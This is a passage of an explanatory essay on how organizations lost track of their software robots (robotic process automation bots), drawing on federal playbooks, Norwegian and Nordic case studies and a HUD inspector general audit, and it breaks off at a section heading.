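# How Oversight of Software Robots Decayed in Organizations, and What This Suggests for AI Agents

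## What software robots are and how firms planned to govern them

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out rule-based office tasks by operating existing programs through their user interface, typing into the same fields and pressing the same buttons as a clerk would. A bot is one such program set up to perform one task or process. From about 2015, banks, telephone companies, outsourcing firms and then government agencies began using bots, and some of these organizations ran hundreds. Many later could not say which bots were running, who was responsible for them or what they had saved. The same questions now arise with AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to choose their own steps towards a goal and act through software tools.

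### One bot and one invoice

Suppose a company receives supplier invoices by email and records them in an accounting system that isn't connected to the mailbox. A clerk opens each message and types the supplier, invoice number and amount into the accounting system. People in the trade call this a swivel-chair process, because the clerk turns from one screen to another. Wewerka and Reichert (2020), in *Robotic Process Automation*, reviewed 63 publications on RPA and found that most of the processes in the case studies were swivel-chair processes.

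The bot repeats the clerk's steps in the same order. It logs in to the mailbox, opens the first unread message and copies the three values from the attachment. Then it logs in to the accounting system, finds the supplier, opens a blank invoice form, pastes the values in, saves the form and moves the message to a folder for finished work. Nobody has to alter the mailbox or the accounting system, because the bot types and clicks through an ordinary user session.

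That session needs a login, and which login the bot uses depends on how it starts. An employee starts an attended bot, which then works with that employee's permissions. An unattended bot starts without anyone at a keyboard, either on a schedule or when something happens, such as a file landing in a folder. *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023) sets the rules for bots at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles property and purchasing for the US government. Under these rules, an attended bot uses the login of its bot custodian, the employee assigned to run it. An unattended bot has its own network account, known as a non-person entity, and a password manager changes the password frequently. Several bots may share an account if they need the same permissions. This reduces the number of accounts, but closing the account to stop one bot also stops the others,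 and if a log records only the account, nobody can tell from it which bot acted.

The fullest public plan for running bots is the *RPA Program Playbook* (2020) from the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network of federal employees who work with the technology. The playbook advised agencies to handle a bot's account much like a new employee's. The bot should get the least access its task requires, a name that nobody could mistake for a person's, and a human listed as its supervisor. Some internal systems require a social security number to create an account, and for those the playbook suggested reserving a range of mock numbers. The usual separation of duties also applies, so no bot should have the access to enter, approve and pay the same invoice, just as no clerk may do all three.

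The bot's rules are written both in its code and in a process design document, which describes the task keystroke by keystroke. The invoice bot's rules might be to enter an invoice if the supplier number exists and the amount matches the purchase order, and otherwise to move the message to a folder for a person to review. A case the bot can't handle reaches a person only if the builder anticipated it and wrote a rule to send it there. The IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, included "human exception management" in its 2017 definition of RPA. Wewerka and Reichert found that none of the other definitions they collected mentioned it.

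An invoice that satisfies the rules and is still wrong causes more trouble. If a supplier sends the same bill twice under two numbers, a clerk may remember the first one, but the bot enters both. In *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a supplement from the Federal RPA Community of Practice, federal staff and industry reviewers pointed out that a single bot can process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch, so one flaw in its logic can do a great deal of damage before anyone looks. They recommended fail-safes in the code, error logs, and points in the workflow where a person must approve certain kinds of transaction, and accepted that these approvals would slow the work down.

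An attended bot runs only when its custodian launches it, so at least one person knows it is running. An unattended bot runs on a schedule until somebody switches it off or something breaks it, whether or not anyone still reads the output.

### How bots spread

Bots were quick to make. According to the Federal RPA Community of Practice, coding should take no more than a week and testing and vetting a few weeks more, and trained office staff with no programming background could do much of the work. Firms did not have to change their old systems. Bots therefore suited work that the IT department had no time for, and one publication in Wewerka and Reichert's review recommended choosing those processes. Business units could also build bots themselves. The technology was cheap compared with replacing an old system, but it could still be expensive. For federal pilots, the Community of Practice's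 playbook cited estimates from $100,000 to more than $1 million per bot, depending on the bot's scope and how much technology the agency had to set up around it.

Interest in RPA rose faster than its use. Wewerka and Reichert counted between one and seven relevant publications a year from 2014 to 2017, then 15 in 2018 and 21 in 2019. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* reports on use, from an online survey the consultancy ran in September 2017. Deloitte's *Robotic process automation (RPA) trends and to-do list for scaling* describes the respondents as executives in charge of shared services, finance, procurement, human resources and similar operations. Of 424 respondents, 53 percent had started with RPA. Only 3 percent of all respondents, about 13 organizations, had reached scale, which Deloitte defined as 50 or more robots. Another 8 percent had between 11 and 50 robots, and 12 percent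 had six to ten. The rest of those who had started, 30 percent of all respondents, had built a trial with at most five robots or had only investigated the idea.

The share of organizations in general using RPA at scale was probably even lower, because these respondents ran the kind of operation that bots suit best and Deloitte sold RPA projects. The survey also shows little about control. Respondents who had already implemented or scaled RPA ranked governance as their smallest challenge, and Deloitte suggested they might already have dealt with it. But there were few such respondents (32 answered the questions on results), and the question was about obstacles to getting bots running, not whether firms could still account for them two years later.

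In August 2018, Mick Mulvaney, then director of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-18-23, *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work* (Mulvaney, 2018). He told 24 major agencies to eliminate unnecessary compliance work and lower the cost of their support operations. He listed RPA among several reforms that their plans "may include", so they did not have to adopt it. They did have to report their progress twice a year, where feasible in staff hours shifted to more valuable work, and otherwise in cost savings or a substitute such as pages of reporting eliminated. Agencies with bots therefore had a reason from the start to count hours. Mulvaney did not ask them to count their bots or name the people responsible for them.

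Federal employees launched the Federal RPA Community of Practice the following year to speed up adoption, with GSA's chief financial officer as its chair. By June 2020 it had nearly 1,000 members from more than 50 agencies, and GSA later reported more than 1,200 members and 65 agencies. The first piece of advice in the playbook is "Just Get Started", provided the agency already has goals, staff, candidate tasks and the support of its executives. The community calculated that saving 20 hours per civilian employee per year would be worth about $3 billion. The numbers in its own survey were as modest as Deloitte's. About 25 federal organizations had a pilot or a few bots, about ten more had at least five, and another five had 20 or more.

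### The intended life of a bot

The people who promoted RPA thought about how to control it. Together, the two federal guides and GSA's rulebook cover a bot from the first idea to the yearly review and assign someone responsibility for nearly every step.

It begins with a proposal. An employee who is tired of typing invoices fills in a form with the name of the process, the number of people who work on it, the hours and volumes involved, the current error rate and the systems it touches. A process expert on the RPA team assesses the idea, and senior managers choose among the candidates. To compare them, the Federal RPA Community of Practice proposed giving each a score of 1, 3, 7 or 9 on three factors and weighting the results:

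total = 2 × suitability + 1 × strategic alignment + 3 × impact

An invoice bot with 9 for suitability, 3 for alignment and 7 for impact would get a weighted total of 18 + 3 + 21 = 42 out of a possible 54. Impact, which includes the labor hours saved, carries half the total weight. The formula has no separate term for the effort of looking after the bot in later years, though a stable process scores higher for suitability.

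Before a developer builds the bot, the process owner (the person or unit responsible for the business process the bot carries out) signs the process design document, which becomes a kind of contract. The Federal RPA Community of Practice also recommended a screen recording of the person who does the work walking through it. The developer then writes the bot in an environment separate from the live systems. The developer and a tester try it out, the process owner confirms the results, and an administrator who has no access to the development environment moves it into live use. The Community of Practice insisted on different people for building, testing and operating because the technology is so simple that one person could otherwise do all three within days.

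The bot needs approval before it goes live. At GSA, the project team completes privacy and security questionnaires. The privacy office decides whether the bot's use of personal data requires a fuller assessment. A security officer can approve a simple bot, but a complex one goes to a security manager. For complex bots, the team must also get approval to access the systems the bot will enter.

Once the bot is live, its custodian watches it if it is attended. If it is unattended, a systems administrator monitors it and responds first when it fails. If the company changes its invoice procedure, the process owner submits a change request, the RPA office approves it, a developer revises the code, and the parties sign an amendment to the design document. An update to the accounting system can also move a field on the screen. To prepare for such updates, the RPA office should list every program,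 screen and login that each bot depends on, and ask the owners of those systems what they plan to change. After a year, the privacy and security offices may require the bot to be recertified.

The playbook has no step for the last stage, retirement. Retiring a bot properly means switching it off and removing the accounts and access it used. The nearest thing to such a step is a passage from another OMB memorandum, M-19-17, which requires agencies to have ways to revoke and destroy the credentials of automated tools. A manager who followed the playbook closely would know how to get a bot an account and whose signatures to collect, but would not have assigned anyone to notice when the company no longer needs the bot.

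The plan also phased in controls as programs grew. During a pilot, the Federal RPA Community of Practice accepted that staff would launch bots, run them until they broke and then fix them, because a handful of bots did not justify the expense of active monitoring. It recommended starting formal monitoring and maintenance at about ten bots, and most of the adopters in Deloitte's survey were still below that number. The supplement on controls reserves some further safeguards, such as a log of developers' access and a record of everyone who has worked on each bot, for programs with more than 20. Delaying controls in this way is economically reasonable, but it depends on somebody noticing that the program has passed the threshold and then documenting the bots that colleagues built earlier. Five months after the playbook appeared, the Federal RPA Community of Practice warned that the step-by-step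 approach of most federal organizations could let RPA programs outpace their controls.

### Three ways to divide the responsibility

Who carries out these steps depends on which part of the organization the bots belong to. Large organizations usually set up a center of excellence, a central team that sets RPA standards and approves, builds or supports bots. Three models of governance differ in how much of this work the central team does itself.

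Under centralized governance, one team builds and runs all the bots, and the business units contribute their knowledge of the process and help with testing. The Federal RPA Community of Practice thought this suited agencies that have little appetite for risk or manage IT centrally. Under federated governance, the business units build and run their own bots and a central team writes the rules, which suits agencies whose bureaus have their own money and staff. Under decentralized governance, the business units build and run bots by themselves. The community's playbook, however, uses "decentralized" for an agency that has several centers of excellence, each with its own programs, because its bureaus' systems differ too much for common standards. The playbook's diagrams do not include a unit that buys a few licenses and answers to no center at all, although such a unit is decentralized in the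 ordinary sense.

Deloitte leaned towards the federated model, which sets targets, methods and choice of vendor centrally and leaves ownership with the business units. In a centralized model, the central team can produce a complete list of bots from its own records, but departments must wait their turn for a developer. In a federated model, the list's accuracy depends on what the units report. With full decentralization, there may be several lists or none, and nobody responsible for combining them.

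### What counts as oversight

Oversight of bots consists of four abilities, and the federal guides contain some provision for each.

- The organization can list its bots. The Federal RPA Community of Practice recommended a repository of all bots with their credentials, the applications they use and the departments they serve.
- It can name who answers for each one. GSA urged agencies to give every bot two people, as Federal News Network reported: a sponsor, usually an executive, who is accountable for it, and a custodian who oversees its daily running. The same pair of roles appears in the federal *Digital Worker Identity Playbook*, a guide to managing the accounts of bots.
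- It can see what each bot does, through logs, error rates and a person who reads them.
- It can correct or stop a bot. That takes somebody with the access, the skill and the authority to do it.

An organization can lose these one at a time. The invoice bot may still be listed under a sponsor who left the company last spring. Its logs may be complete, but nobody reads them. An administrator may know that it is entering duplicates but hesitate to switch it off because nobody knows what other work runs under the same account. Oversight has decayed once any of the four is lost while the bot is still running, or after it has stopped but its account is still open.

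Oversight that appears to have decayed often never existed. For example, one company's security office might recertify its invoice bot in the first and second years, then miss the third review because the reviewer changed jobs. Another company might have a policy requiring the same yearly review that nobody has ever carried out, so the control exists only on paper. In the third year, the two companies would look identical from outside, each with a policy, a running bot and no recent review, but they would need different repairs. The first would have to replace the reviewer and make sure that reviews continue when the next one leaves. The second would have to find out why people ignored the rule from the beginning. The policy may have given the job to no one, or to an office without the staff to do it.

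An unadopted recommendation or a deliberately dropped control can be mistaken for a lapse or a control on paper. Both federal guides were explicitly advisory, so a check they recommend became a control only where an agency adopted it. In March 2020 GSA deliberately removed the requirement that system owners approve simple bots, citing updated risk considerations and process changes. Whether or not that was wise, it was a documented decision with a date. A lapse seldom leaves such a trace, so an auditor has to infer it from the records. Signed reviews for some years and then none suggest a lapse, while a file that was empty from the start points to a control on paper.

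## Bots built outside the IT department

At many companies that adopted RPA early, business units built the bots, and the IT department was barely involved or did not know about them at first. This made it harder to keep a complete list of bots. But the units had good reasons to build their own, and some researchers thought they should.

### Why business units did not wait

Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015), in *The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation*, estimated that IT departments spent between 30 and 70 percent of their effort and money on maintaining old systems. A request to save a few clerks some typing had to compete with every other project in the company for what was left. At Leeds Building Society, a British mortgage lender, a manager told the researchers that changes had usually taken nine to 18 months to put in place, compared with six to eight weeks for a bot.

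Some managers deployed bots without asking IT. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes a 2010 trial at the British mobile operator. Wayne Butterfield, who ran its back office, had a bot carry out SIM swaps, in which a customer gets a new SIM card but keeps the old number. He had not told the IT department. The bot worked so fast that the company's fraud and security team went looking for an intruder. Butterfield nearly lost his job when the team traced the activity to him. He later said he would probably do it again, because a project that seeks permission for everything can get stuck in governance for years.

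O2 then compared the bot with process management software that its IT department already used. Each tool automated two processes, the bot within two weeks and the IT department's software within three. But O2 expected automating ten processes to pay for itself in ten months with bots, and in up to three years with the other software. The difference came from staffing. The IT department's software needed IT developers. The bots looked cheap partly because Butterfield could build them with people from his own process improvement team, whom the back office was already paying, without changing his budget.

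In Forrester's *Operating Models Must Evolve To Address RPA Gaps*, an analyst who had taken more than 200 inquiries about RPA in six months explained that a business unit could download free software, build a bot in a few days without a requirements document, and pay for the project out of the time it saved. Companies normally learn about new software from specifications, budget requests, and orders for developers' time, so a bot built without these could be missing from central records unless somebody reported it. The analyst also found that several central controls were still in early development, including version control, testing after changes to an application, and the ability to restore an earlier version.

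### Whether to keep bots apart from IT

In *The Coming of Lightweight IT*, Bygstad (2015) used "lightweight IT" to mean technology that is cheap and easy to get, and that users or vendors often install without the IT department. He contrasted it with heavyweight IT, the traditional systems and databases that specialists run and link together ever more closely, at growing expense. Drawing on four cases in health care, he argued that organizations should connect lightweight IT only loosely to these main systems. He had in mind mobile apps, sensors and employees' own devices, but RPA also fits the description.

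People who run heavyweight IT care about method, quality and security, and usually struggle with complexity, rising costs and long backlogs. Those who work with lightweight IT experiment and accept some failures, and they tend to end up with isolated gadgets and problems of security and privacy. Bygstad thought that the heavyweight culture would suit lightweight projects badly and that few IT departments had people to spare for them, but that an independent unit inside the IT department could do the work. Technology outside the IT department's control is more commonly called shadow IT, which suggests something illicit. Godefroid, Plattfaut and Niehaves (2021) pointed out in *IT Outside of the IT Department* that Bygstad's term, lightweight IT, takes a positive view.

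Willcocks and colleagues objected that Bygstad acknowledged the risks of bypassing IT but offered no practical way to deal with them. They wanted his definition of lightweight IT to require consistency with the organization's IT governance, security, architecture and infrastructure. At O2 and at a large European utility, business staff had started using bots on a small scale without the IT department noticing. The researchers reported that RPA took off at both companies only after IT became involved and was satisfied with it. They wanted IT to have more say than Bygstad did, but like him they didn't want to put it in charge. They thought business operations should lead, because building a bot requires knowledge of the process more than skill in programming.

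*Mature Capabilities in the Energy Sector* (2015), by the same three researchers, describes the utility in more detail and shows that its use of RPA grew considerably before IT actively supported it. The utility began in earnest in 2008 with licenses for ten robots. (A "robot" in these studies is one software license, so many robots can run the same bot.) As the activity increased, IT managers noticed the load on their systems and asked whether they should take RPA over. The RPA team persuaded them to leave it with business operations, and by 2012 the team had 85 robots running on an assortment of servers in different countries. It went to IT for help when it wanted 300 robots and needed a uniform infrastructure.

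Blue Prism, which sells RPA software, sponsored this research, and the cases are success stories. They are good evidence of how programs grew, but the researchers did not check whether the programs lost track of any bots as they grew.

### Three Norwegian organizations

Osmundsen, Iden and Bygstad (2019), in *Organizing Robotic Process Automation*, studied what happens when business units manage RPA. In 2017 and 2018 they interviewed 26 people: seven at a regional bank, eight at a government center that provides accounting and payroll services to state bodies, and 11 at an international energy company. All three organizations were early adopters that kept RPA out of the IT department, but they differed widely in how far they spread the work. The study also tested Bygstad's own advice.

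The bank had a single RPA team, in its process optimization department. The bank wanted to renew its processes, which its IT department had failed to do, and it recruited ordinary bank staff to build the bots. By April 2017 the bots had carried out about 100,000 tasks. The IT department objected that RPA was programming and that the bank should keep all its programmers together. It worried that the builders lacked proper training and did not follow established methods, and it would have preferred to connect the bank's systems directly. A member of the RPA team said that people in IT considered bots "a poor man's integration tool" and would have prohibited them if they could. The dispute was also about territory, because improving processes had been IT's job for years.

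This account of the dispute comes mainly from the RPA team, and only one of the seven people interviewed at the bank was an IT manager. IT's worries had some basis. The RPA project manager admitted that the bots needed more monitoring and maintenance than the team had expected a year earlier, when it had just wanted to get started.

The government center, which had 400 employees, ran RPA as a joint program of its two main business units. By October 2017 it had chosen nine processes to automate, including account reconciliation and the creation of new vendor accounts. Outside consultants helped build the first bots and trained staff to take over. The project owner kept development away from IT, reasoning that employees who knew the processes would keep the center in compliance with the many regulations that apply to it.

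The energy company went furthest. It began experimenting in late 2016 and decided against a central RPA team. A few people coordinated the effort and controlled the software licenses, while employees in the business units learned to analyze their own processes and build bots for them. By May 2018, about 350 employees had taken the basic training. The company met its target of having 50 robots in operation during 2017, which saved an estimated 1,200 hours of manual work a month. For 2018 it aimed to save 200,000 hours, nearly 14 times that rate.

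In January 2018, the energy company created the central team it had earlier rejected, with five full-time employees. The team coordinated projects, organized training and helped where necessary, but the business units still built the bots and were responsible for them. Given the new target, the company may have created the team as much to prepare for growth as to regain control.

Letting employees build their own bots had benefits. Employees in all three organizations were enthusiastic about learning to automate their work. At the energy company, they could now fix small problems they had reported to IT, which IT had rejected as too expensive or never prioritized. To build a bot, they had to think through how they did the job, and this gave them ideas for improving it. They also understood the bots better than anyone else. One energy company employee said that IT might be able to tell that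 something was wrong with a bot, but only the business could tell what it was. For the same reason, a central office with a perfect list of bots could miss an invoice error that a clerk would notice at once.

Problems arose when anyone needed to know what was happening in other departments. Each unit judged its own candidates for automation and tended to pick small, easy processes over the ones that mattered most to the organization. Some employees spent a long time on a bot before somebody stopped the project. Many built bots on top of their ordinary duties, which sometimes suffered. Units also automated parts of a process without consulting the process owner. If a bot in purchasing handles one step of a process that ends in finance, the process owner may not know the bot exists.

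An interviewee at an energy company warned that too many bots would produce "a sort of spaghetti-solution which you easily can lose track of". This doesn't mean that the company had lost any. Osmundsen and colleagues likewise predicted that organizations without consistent central governance would lose track of their bots over time, but they gave no example of a missing bot. The energy company's control of licenses must have given it at least a rough count of its bots, but a license doesn't show what a bot does or who looks after it.

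*A Governance Model for Managing Lightweight IT* (Bygstad and Iden, 2017) had already described technology acquired by local units as a challenge for many organizations. The Norwegian study took this further and proposed two remedies, which moved Bygstad some way towards his critics. An organization could leave RPA loosely connected to IT at first, to encourage enthusiasm, and tighten the connection later. Or it could let business units go on building bots while a central body, not necessarily the IT department, set priorities and kept track of all the projects.

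### Shared control at Nordea and an ICT company

Nordea, a large Nordic bank, let its business units start RPA projects separately and later centralized the work. Its retail bank had the first project, and in SSON's *Why is Robotics so in Favor?*, the manager in charge said the challenge was to turn RPA into a service for every part of the bank. Nordea's *More time for the human touch thanks to robotics* describes how another unit, Transaction Banking, began exploring RPA in early 2017 and then set up its own small team. As similar projects appeared elsewhere in the bank, Nordea established a center of excellence that absorbed these teams and began managing and developing bots for the whole bank. Business staff continued to suggest processes to automate. The bank eventually had almost 100 employees working on RPA, and its bots handled about five million cases a year.

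Nordea's promotional account explains the merger as a way to share knowledge and create common rules, and mentions no lost bots. *Governance models for robotic process automation* (Kedziora and Penttinen, 2020) is a teaching case based on the bank's experience, in which three of its robotics managers discuss the state of the program. Students weigh the pros and cons of different governance models for infrastructure, development and maintenance. Any company that uses RPA on a fairly large scale still has to decide how to govern all three after it sets up a central team.

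Kämäräinen's master's thesis, *Managing Robotic Process Automation* (2018), examined federated governance in more detail through eight interviews at an information technology company with more than 20,000 employees. The company's central team, called the hub, was part of the group's IT department. It ran the shared RPA platform, bought the licenses, dealt with vendors, organized training and wrote guidelines. Each country had a local team, called a spoke, that looked for suitable processes and built the bots. The business unit that had ordered a bot owned it afterwards. But only the hub could put a bot into live use, so every bot passed through one central point, unlike at the energy company.

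The interviewees valued this arrangement because the spokes learned from one another and did not have to run a platform themselves. Some also thought that the hub's control improved quality. The interviewees had hoped to reuse parts of each other's bots too, but the countries' IT systems differed so much that one manager knew of only one component that had worked in another country.

Their main complaint was that the hub was slow. One interviewee said that the spoke answered requests within hours and the hub took days. The spoke's developers were not allowed to test bots in the last environment before live use, so bots went back and forth between the teams. In one case the hub spent five weeks repeating tests that the spoke had already done. Of 20 attempts to solve technical problems together, two led to a meeting. Earlier, when the division of work between the hub and local IT was unclear,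 some tasks did not get done.

Central control also created risks. Developers could not see which robot the hub would assign to a job, so they had to request user IDs for every robot, which presumably left robots with access they didn't need. On the shared platform, a change to one country's IT system could stop another country's bot. The company still needed a map of which bots depended on which systems. By 2018 roles had become clearer, but interviewees expected the company to run short of people to control the bots as more bots were added.

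Six of the eight interviewees belonged to the Finnish spoke, so the complaints about the hub came mostly from the people who had to wait for it. The manager of the group's RPA program defended the restrictions, saying that if anyone other than the administrators had access to the live environment, someone would sooner or later make a big and expensive mistake.

### Decentralization or too few people

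The ICT company's experience raises the possibility that any program loses oversight once it has more bots than its staff can look after, whoever builds them, and that decentralization is not the real cause. Willcocks and colleagues found that RPA could succeed under all three governance models, but each had a weakness. Separate units got quick results, but their standards diverged. Federated programs struggled to impose common discipline on many units. Central teams were expensive to set up and could become a bottleneck.

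The right explanation seems to depend on the part of oversight in question. Whether a company has a reliable list of its bots depends mostly on who builds them. At the European utility, a central team assessed the candidate processes, and users and developers signed a document before development began. Two controllers could then run 300 robots, partly because those robots carried out only about 25 processes. At O2, three developers automated 15 core processes, which 160 robots carried out. A company can therefore buy many more licenses without making its list of bots much longer. But each new builder may create bots that nobody else knows about, and the energy company had trained 350 people. A company with only five bots can still compile the list by asking around, so decentralization makes the list unreliable only once the program is too large for that.

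Monitoring and correcting the bots depends more on having enough staff. The ICT company's hub decided what went into live use, so it could presumably have listed every bot, but it was slow to act when one needed a change. The bank's single RPA team had underestimated how much monitoring its bots would need. Local builders may do better at this because they are more likely to notice wrong output, provided their managers give them time to look.

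The two causes are hard to separate because each can lead to the other. Business units started building bots because IT departments were short of time. Nordea and the energy company then set up central teams as bots spread, and other organizations later moved towards central control too. A survey might well find the most central control in the companies that had found their bots hardest to track. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development, by contrast, planned to decentralize after its RPA contract ended. To isolate the effect of decentralization, a study would have to compare organizations with similar numbers of bots and staff, and check each one's list of bots against the accounts and scheduled jobs on its systems. None of these studies did so.

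Interviews at early adopters can show why people bypassed the IT department, how they divided the work and which tasks neither team handled. They can't show how many bots an organization has lost track of, because interviewees can't report bots that everyone has forgotten. The Norwegian interviews also took place early in the bots' lives. The energy company's formal program was only about a year old at the time of the last interview, and most of the employees who had built its bots were probably still there to explain them.

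## Bots that lose the people responsible for them

When a bot goes live, several people usually know it well. The employee or contractor who built it can explain its rules, the process owner has just approved them, and a manager wanted it to save staff time. All of them may change jobs while the bot keeps running. If nobody takes over from them, the bot becomes orphaned, meaning that no current employee is responsible for it or its account.

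### How a bot becomes orphaned

Suppose a contractor built the invoice bot for the accounts payable team. When the contract ends after a year, the contractor gives the office that runs the company's bots the design document and a login. An analyst there agrees to look after the bot alongside her other work, but it runs every night without help, so she seldom thinks about it. Then the company moves accounts payable into a shared service center. The register of bots still lists the head of accounts payable as the sponsor, but that post no longer exists, and the manager of the new center has never heard of the bot. Some months later the analyst leaves the company, and her manager collects her laptop and closes her accounts. The bot's own account isn't on the manager's checklist, so it stays open and the bot keeps running every night.

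Nobody in this story broke a rule, but people passed on less knowledge of the bot at each handover. The contractor knew how it worked. The analyst knew only that it existed and how to restart it, and the manager of the service center knew neither.

A bot's account can also stay active after the bot is gone. If the service center buys software that reads invoices by itself, someone may switch off the bot but forget to close its account, which can still enter invoices in the old system.

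Whether anyone notices that a bot has lost its owner depends partly on how the bot logs in. In 2018 the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) ran a pilot in which the bot worked under credentials derived from a human employee's. Such a bot should fail when the agency cancels that employee's credentials, and the people waiting for its output will look into why and find out that it has lost its owner. There is no such warning when an unattended bot has its own account, because canceling the owner's credentials doesn't stop it.

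Generic usernames and shared passwords make a bot's owner harder to trace. Writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, the internal controls manager Poonam Gupta listed both among the most common pitfalls in setting up bots. If the invoice bot shares a login called "finance2" with two other bots and a clerk, the login records won't show who set up the bot.

Organizations often fail to close the accounts of people who leave, even though those people appear on a payroll or a contract. MeriTalk reported on an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, that covered 52 departed employees who had used their own devices for work. The IRS had left 23 of them in the program that gave those devices access until the auditors pointed it out. None of the 23 had used the access after leaving. Contractors seem harder still to track. In April 2023 the IRS listed 18,454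 contractor employees as active, but its inspector general found that the contracts of about a tenth of them were already over, according to The Washington Times (2024). Thirteen of those people still had network access. In nearly 300 cases, investigators couldn't tell what access a former contractor might still have because the IRS could not find the person's identification number. These figures cover only people and don't show how often bots keep their access, though a bot has no last day at work to prompt anyone to check.

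Responsibility can also be unclear from the beginning. Noppen, Beerepoot and colleagues (2020), in *How to Keep RPA Maintainable?*, warned that when business units and the IT department work on bots together, people may not know which of them owns what. They drew up 11 guidelines from the literature, interviews at four Dutch organizations and a survey of experts. They suggested that the center of excellence lend an expert to any business unit that can't yet build bots by itself, and all the experts who answered agreed at least moderately. The guidelines also cover development standards, technical reviews before launch and advance notice of software updates, but not what should happen to the bots when the borrowed expert goes back or a builder leaves.

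### Three offices and an expired contract

*HUD’s Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) is the most detailed public account of a program that kept changing hands. It comes from the Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog within the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The evaluators interviewed managers and staff about every bot that HUD reported as in production, and reviewed the detailed records of five recent projects.

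HUD's finance office started the program in October 2018 and put its first bot into production in February 2020. The information office took over in December 2020, and its chief digital services officer managed the program. That post became vacant in April 2022, and the program moved to the chief technology officer's part of the information office.

Contractors did most of the development and much of the day-to-day operation. Until March 2021 they worked under two broad contracts, for financial services and for redesigning business processes, and the contract documents that HUD gave the evaluators did not mention RPA. The finance office couldn't show how much of the money it had spent on bots. HUD then signed a contract specifically for RPA, at about $1.2 million for the first year, but decided not to renew it when it expired in March 2022. The program lost its contractor and its manager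 within about a month of each other. HUD intended to keep paying for the software licenses and to have its own employees support the existing bots, with limited help from contractors.

There were two such employees, both with other roles in the information office, and RPA was not always their main concern. Officials admitted that their staff had little training in the technology and could not properly maintain a bot if it stopped working or needed changes. HUD also gave up on at least nine bots still in planning or development. When Federal Times asked in March 2023 how the department might staff the work in future, HUD offered no further details.

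When the information office took over, it inherited a list of about 40 ideas for bots from the finance office, and HUD OIG found no evidence that anyone had updated it since. The information office had not asked other parts of HUD for new ideas, because it couldn't have built more bots. None of the five recent projects that the evaluators examined had a budget, a schedule or the shared site where staff should have stored the documents. Three had incomplete descriptions of the process that the bot was to carry out. Two lacked a complete implementation plan, which was supposed to ensure that the process owner had reviewed and approved the bot. A newcomer would have had to learn about these bots mainly by asking the people who had worked on them, many of whom were contractors.

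### Fourteen bots on the list and seven in use

In March 2022 the information office reported that HUD had 14 bots in production. HUD OIG checked this with the offices that were supposed to be using them.

Two of the 14 bots had been failures from the start, and the offices they were meant for had abandoned them. One had to do with security awareness training, and the other sent announcement letters to grant recipients. Three more were finished, but nobody had yet used them in production. The remaining nine included two pairs that each ran as a single process. Users thought of each pair as one bot, so by their count there were seven. The user of one bot also complained of inaccurate results and thought the office might go back to doing the work by hand.

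The double counting is partly a matter of definition. Each bot in the two pairs had its own name and identification number, so someone counting programs instead of processes could reasonably arrive at nine. The other five were not in production under any definition.

The information office also claimed that the bots saved 13,644 hours of labor a year, but the users' figures came to 1,015 hours, or 7 percent of that. The information office had added up estimates that the users' offices had made beforehand, and one bot accounted for two thirds of the total. HUD had designed it to summarize reports for financial audits and expected it to save 9,100 hours a year, but it took about three years to develop. By then, employees had processed the transactions by hand, and nobody had used the bot in production. HUD expected another bot to save 2,100 hours, then reduced its scope, which lowered the expected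 saving to 24 hours. The information office also counted 500 hours for each of three bots that helped with internal billing, although the original estimate was 500 hours for all three together. The figure of 1,015 hours is much more believable, but it too rests on what users told the evaluators.

HUD did not track the cost of each bot, so the known amounts are minimums. It spent at least $489,885 on a bot to email employees who were overdue for security training. The bot took more than 18 months to build, would have saved 100 hours a year, and was one of the three that nobody had used. HUD OIG thought the department's ordinary spreadsheet and email programs could have done the job. Another bot, which reassigned employees' roles in an IT system, cost at least $408,238 and saved 316 hours a year. If HUD used it for five years, each hour saved would cost about $250. The bot for grant letters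 cost at least $104,811 before officials decided it was no better than the mail merge they already had.

Abandoning that last bot was sensible. The oversight failure was that the information office kept listing it as in production and counting 80 hours a year of savings from it.

### What the central office did not know

The information office didn't know that two of its bots were out of use, or that a third, which employees relied on for real work, was running in an environment meant only for development and testing. Organizations keep such environments separate so that developers can change things without disturbing anyone's work. When a bot does real work there, those changes can disrupt it.

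HUD should have been able to find both problems in the bots' logs. Its RPA platform could collect records from all the bots in one place, showing how often each one ran and whether it succeeded, but the platform was not storing these records. Neither HUD officials nor the contractor who administered the system knew this. HUD's policy called for the information office to monitor the logs, and any attempt to do so would have shown that they were missing.

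The office also did not reliably know who could use the system. One employee who had received access to test a bot still had it more than two years after HUD abandoned the project. Another user had kept access for almost a year without needing it. The user list that HUD first gave the evaluators did not show that five people had permission to change files. During a demonstration, one user opened an environment that, according to the list, they could not access. The evaluators did not test everyone's access, so there may have been more such cases.

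HUD's list of bots became unreliable even though the information office was in charge of developing and managing them, and other offices took part mainly as clients. This suggests that business units building their own bots is not the only reason such lists become unreliable. There were only 14 bots, and the evaluators found none missing from the list, but the information about their status was wrong. HUD OIG corrected it largely by asking the users, which the information office could also have done.

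The evidence that the handovers were to blame is indirect. HUD OIG blamed weak controls and a shortage of staff, and did not single out the moves from one office to another. It also didn't show that the finance office had ever had a better count. Some of the oversight had probably never existed. For example, HUD's policy required a yearly assessment of each bot, but the information office did not carry these out. More than three years after the program began, officials still described it as a pilot. The handovers may have mattered mostly because HUD had so little in writing that it relied on the knowledge of people it kept replacing.

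*Theorising Robotic Process Automation as Socio-Technical Change* (Doolin, Techatassanasoontorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a university that fared better despite some of the same difficulties. It follows the university's first bot, which processed applications from school leavers, for three years from late 2019. Over that time, the IT manager who had sponsored the project became deputy chief information officer, and the project's support analyst moved to another role. Plans for more bots stalled because the IT team was short of time and money. But about two years after the bot went live, the admissions manager was still the process owner and the developer who had built it was still there. Admissions staff also regularly handled the applications that the bot couldn't process, so they noticed when it rejected ones it should have accepted.

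The university insisted from the start on building the bot itself while the vendor trained its developer. HUD paid contractors to do the work and lost most of the skill when their contract expired. The comparison proves little, because one bot is much easier to look after than HUD's 14. Still, it suggests that an organization can cope with many staff changes if the process owner stays and an employee can modify the bot.

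### No owner, an absent owner and an owner who cannot see

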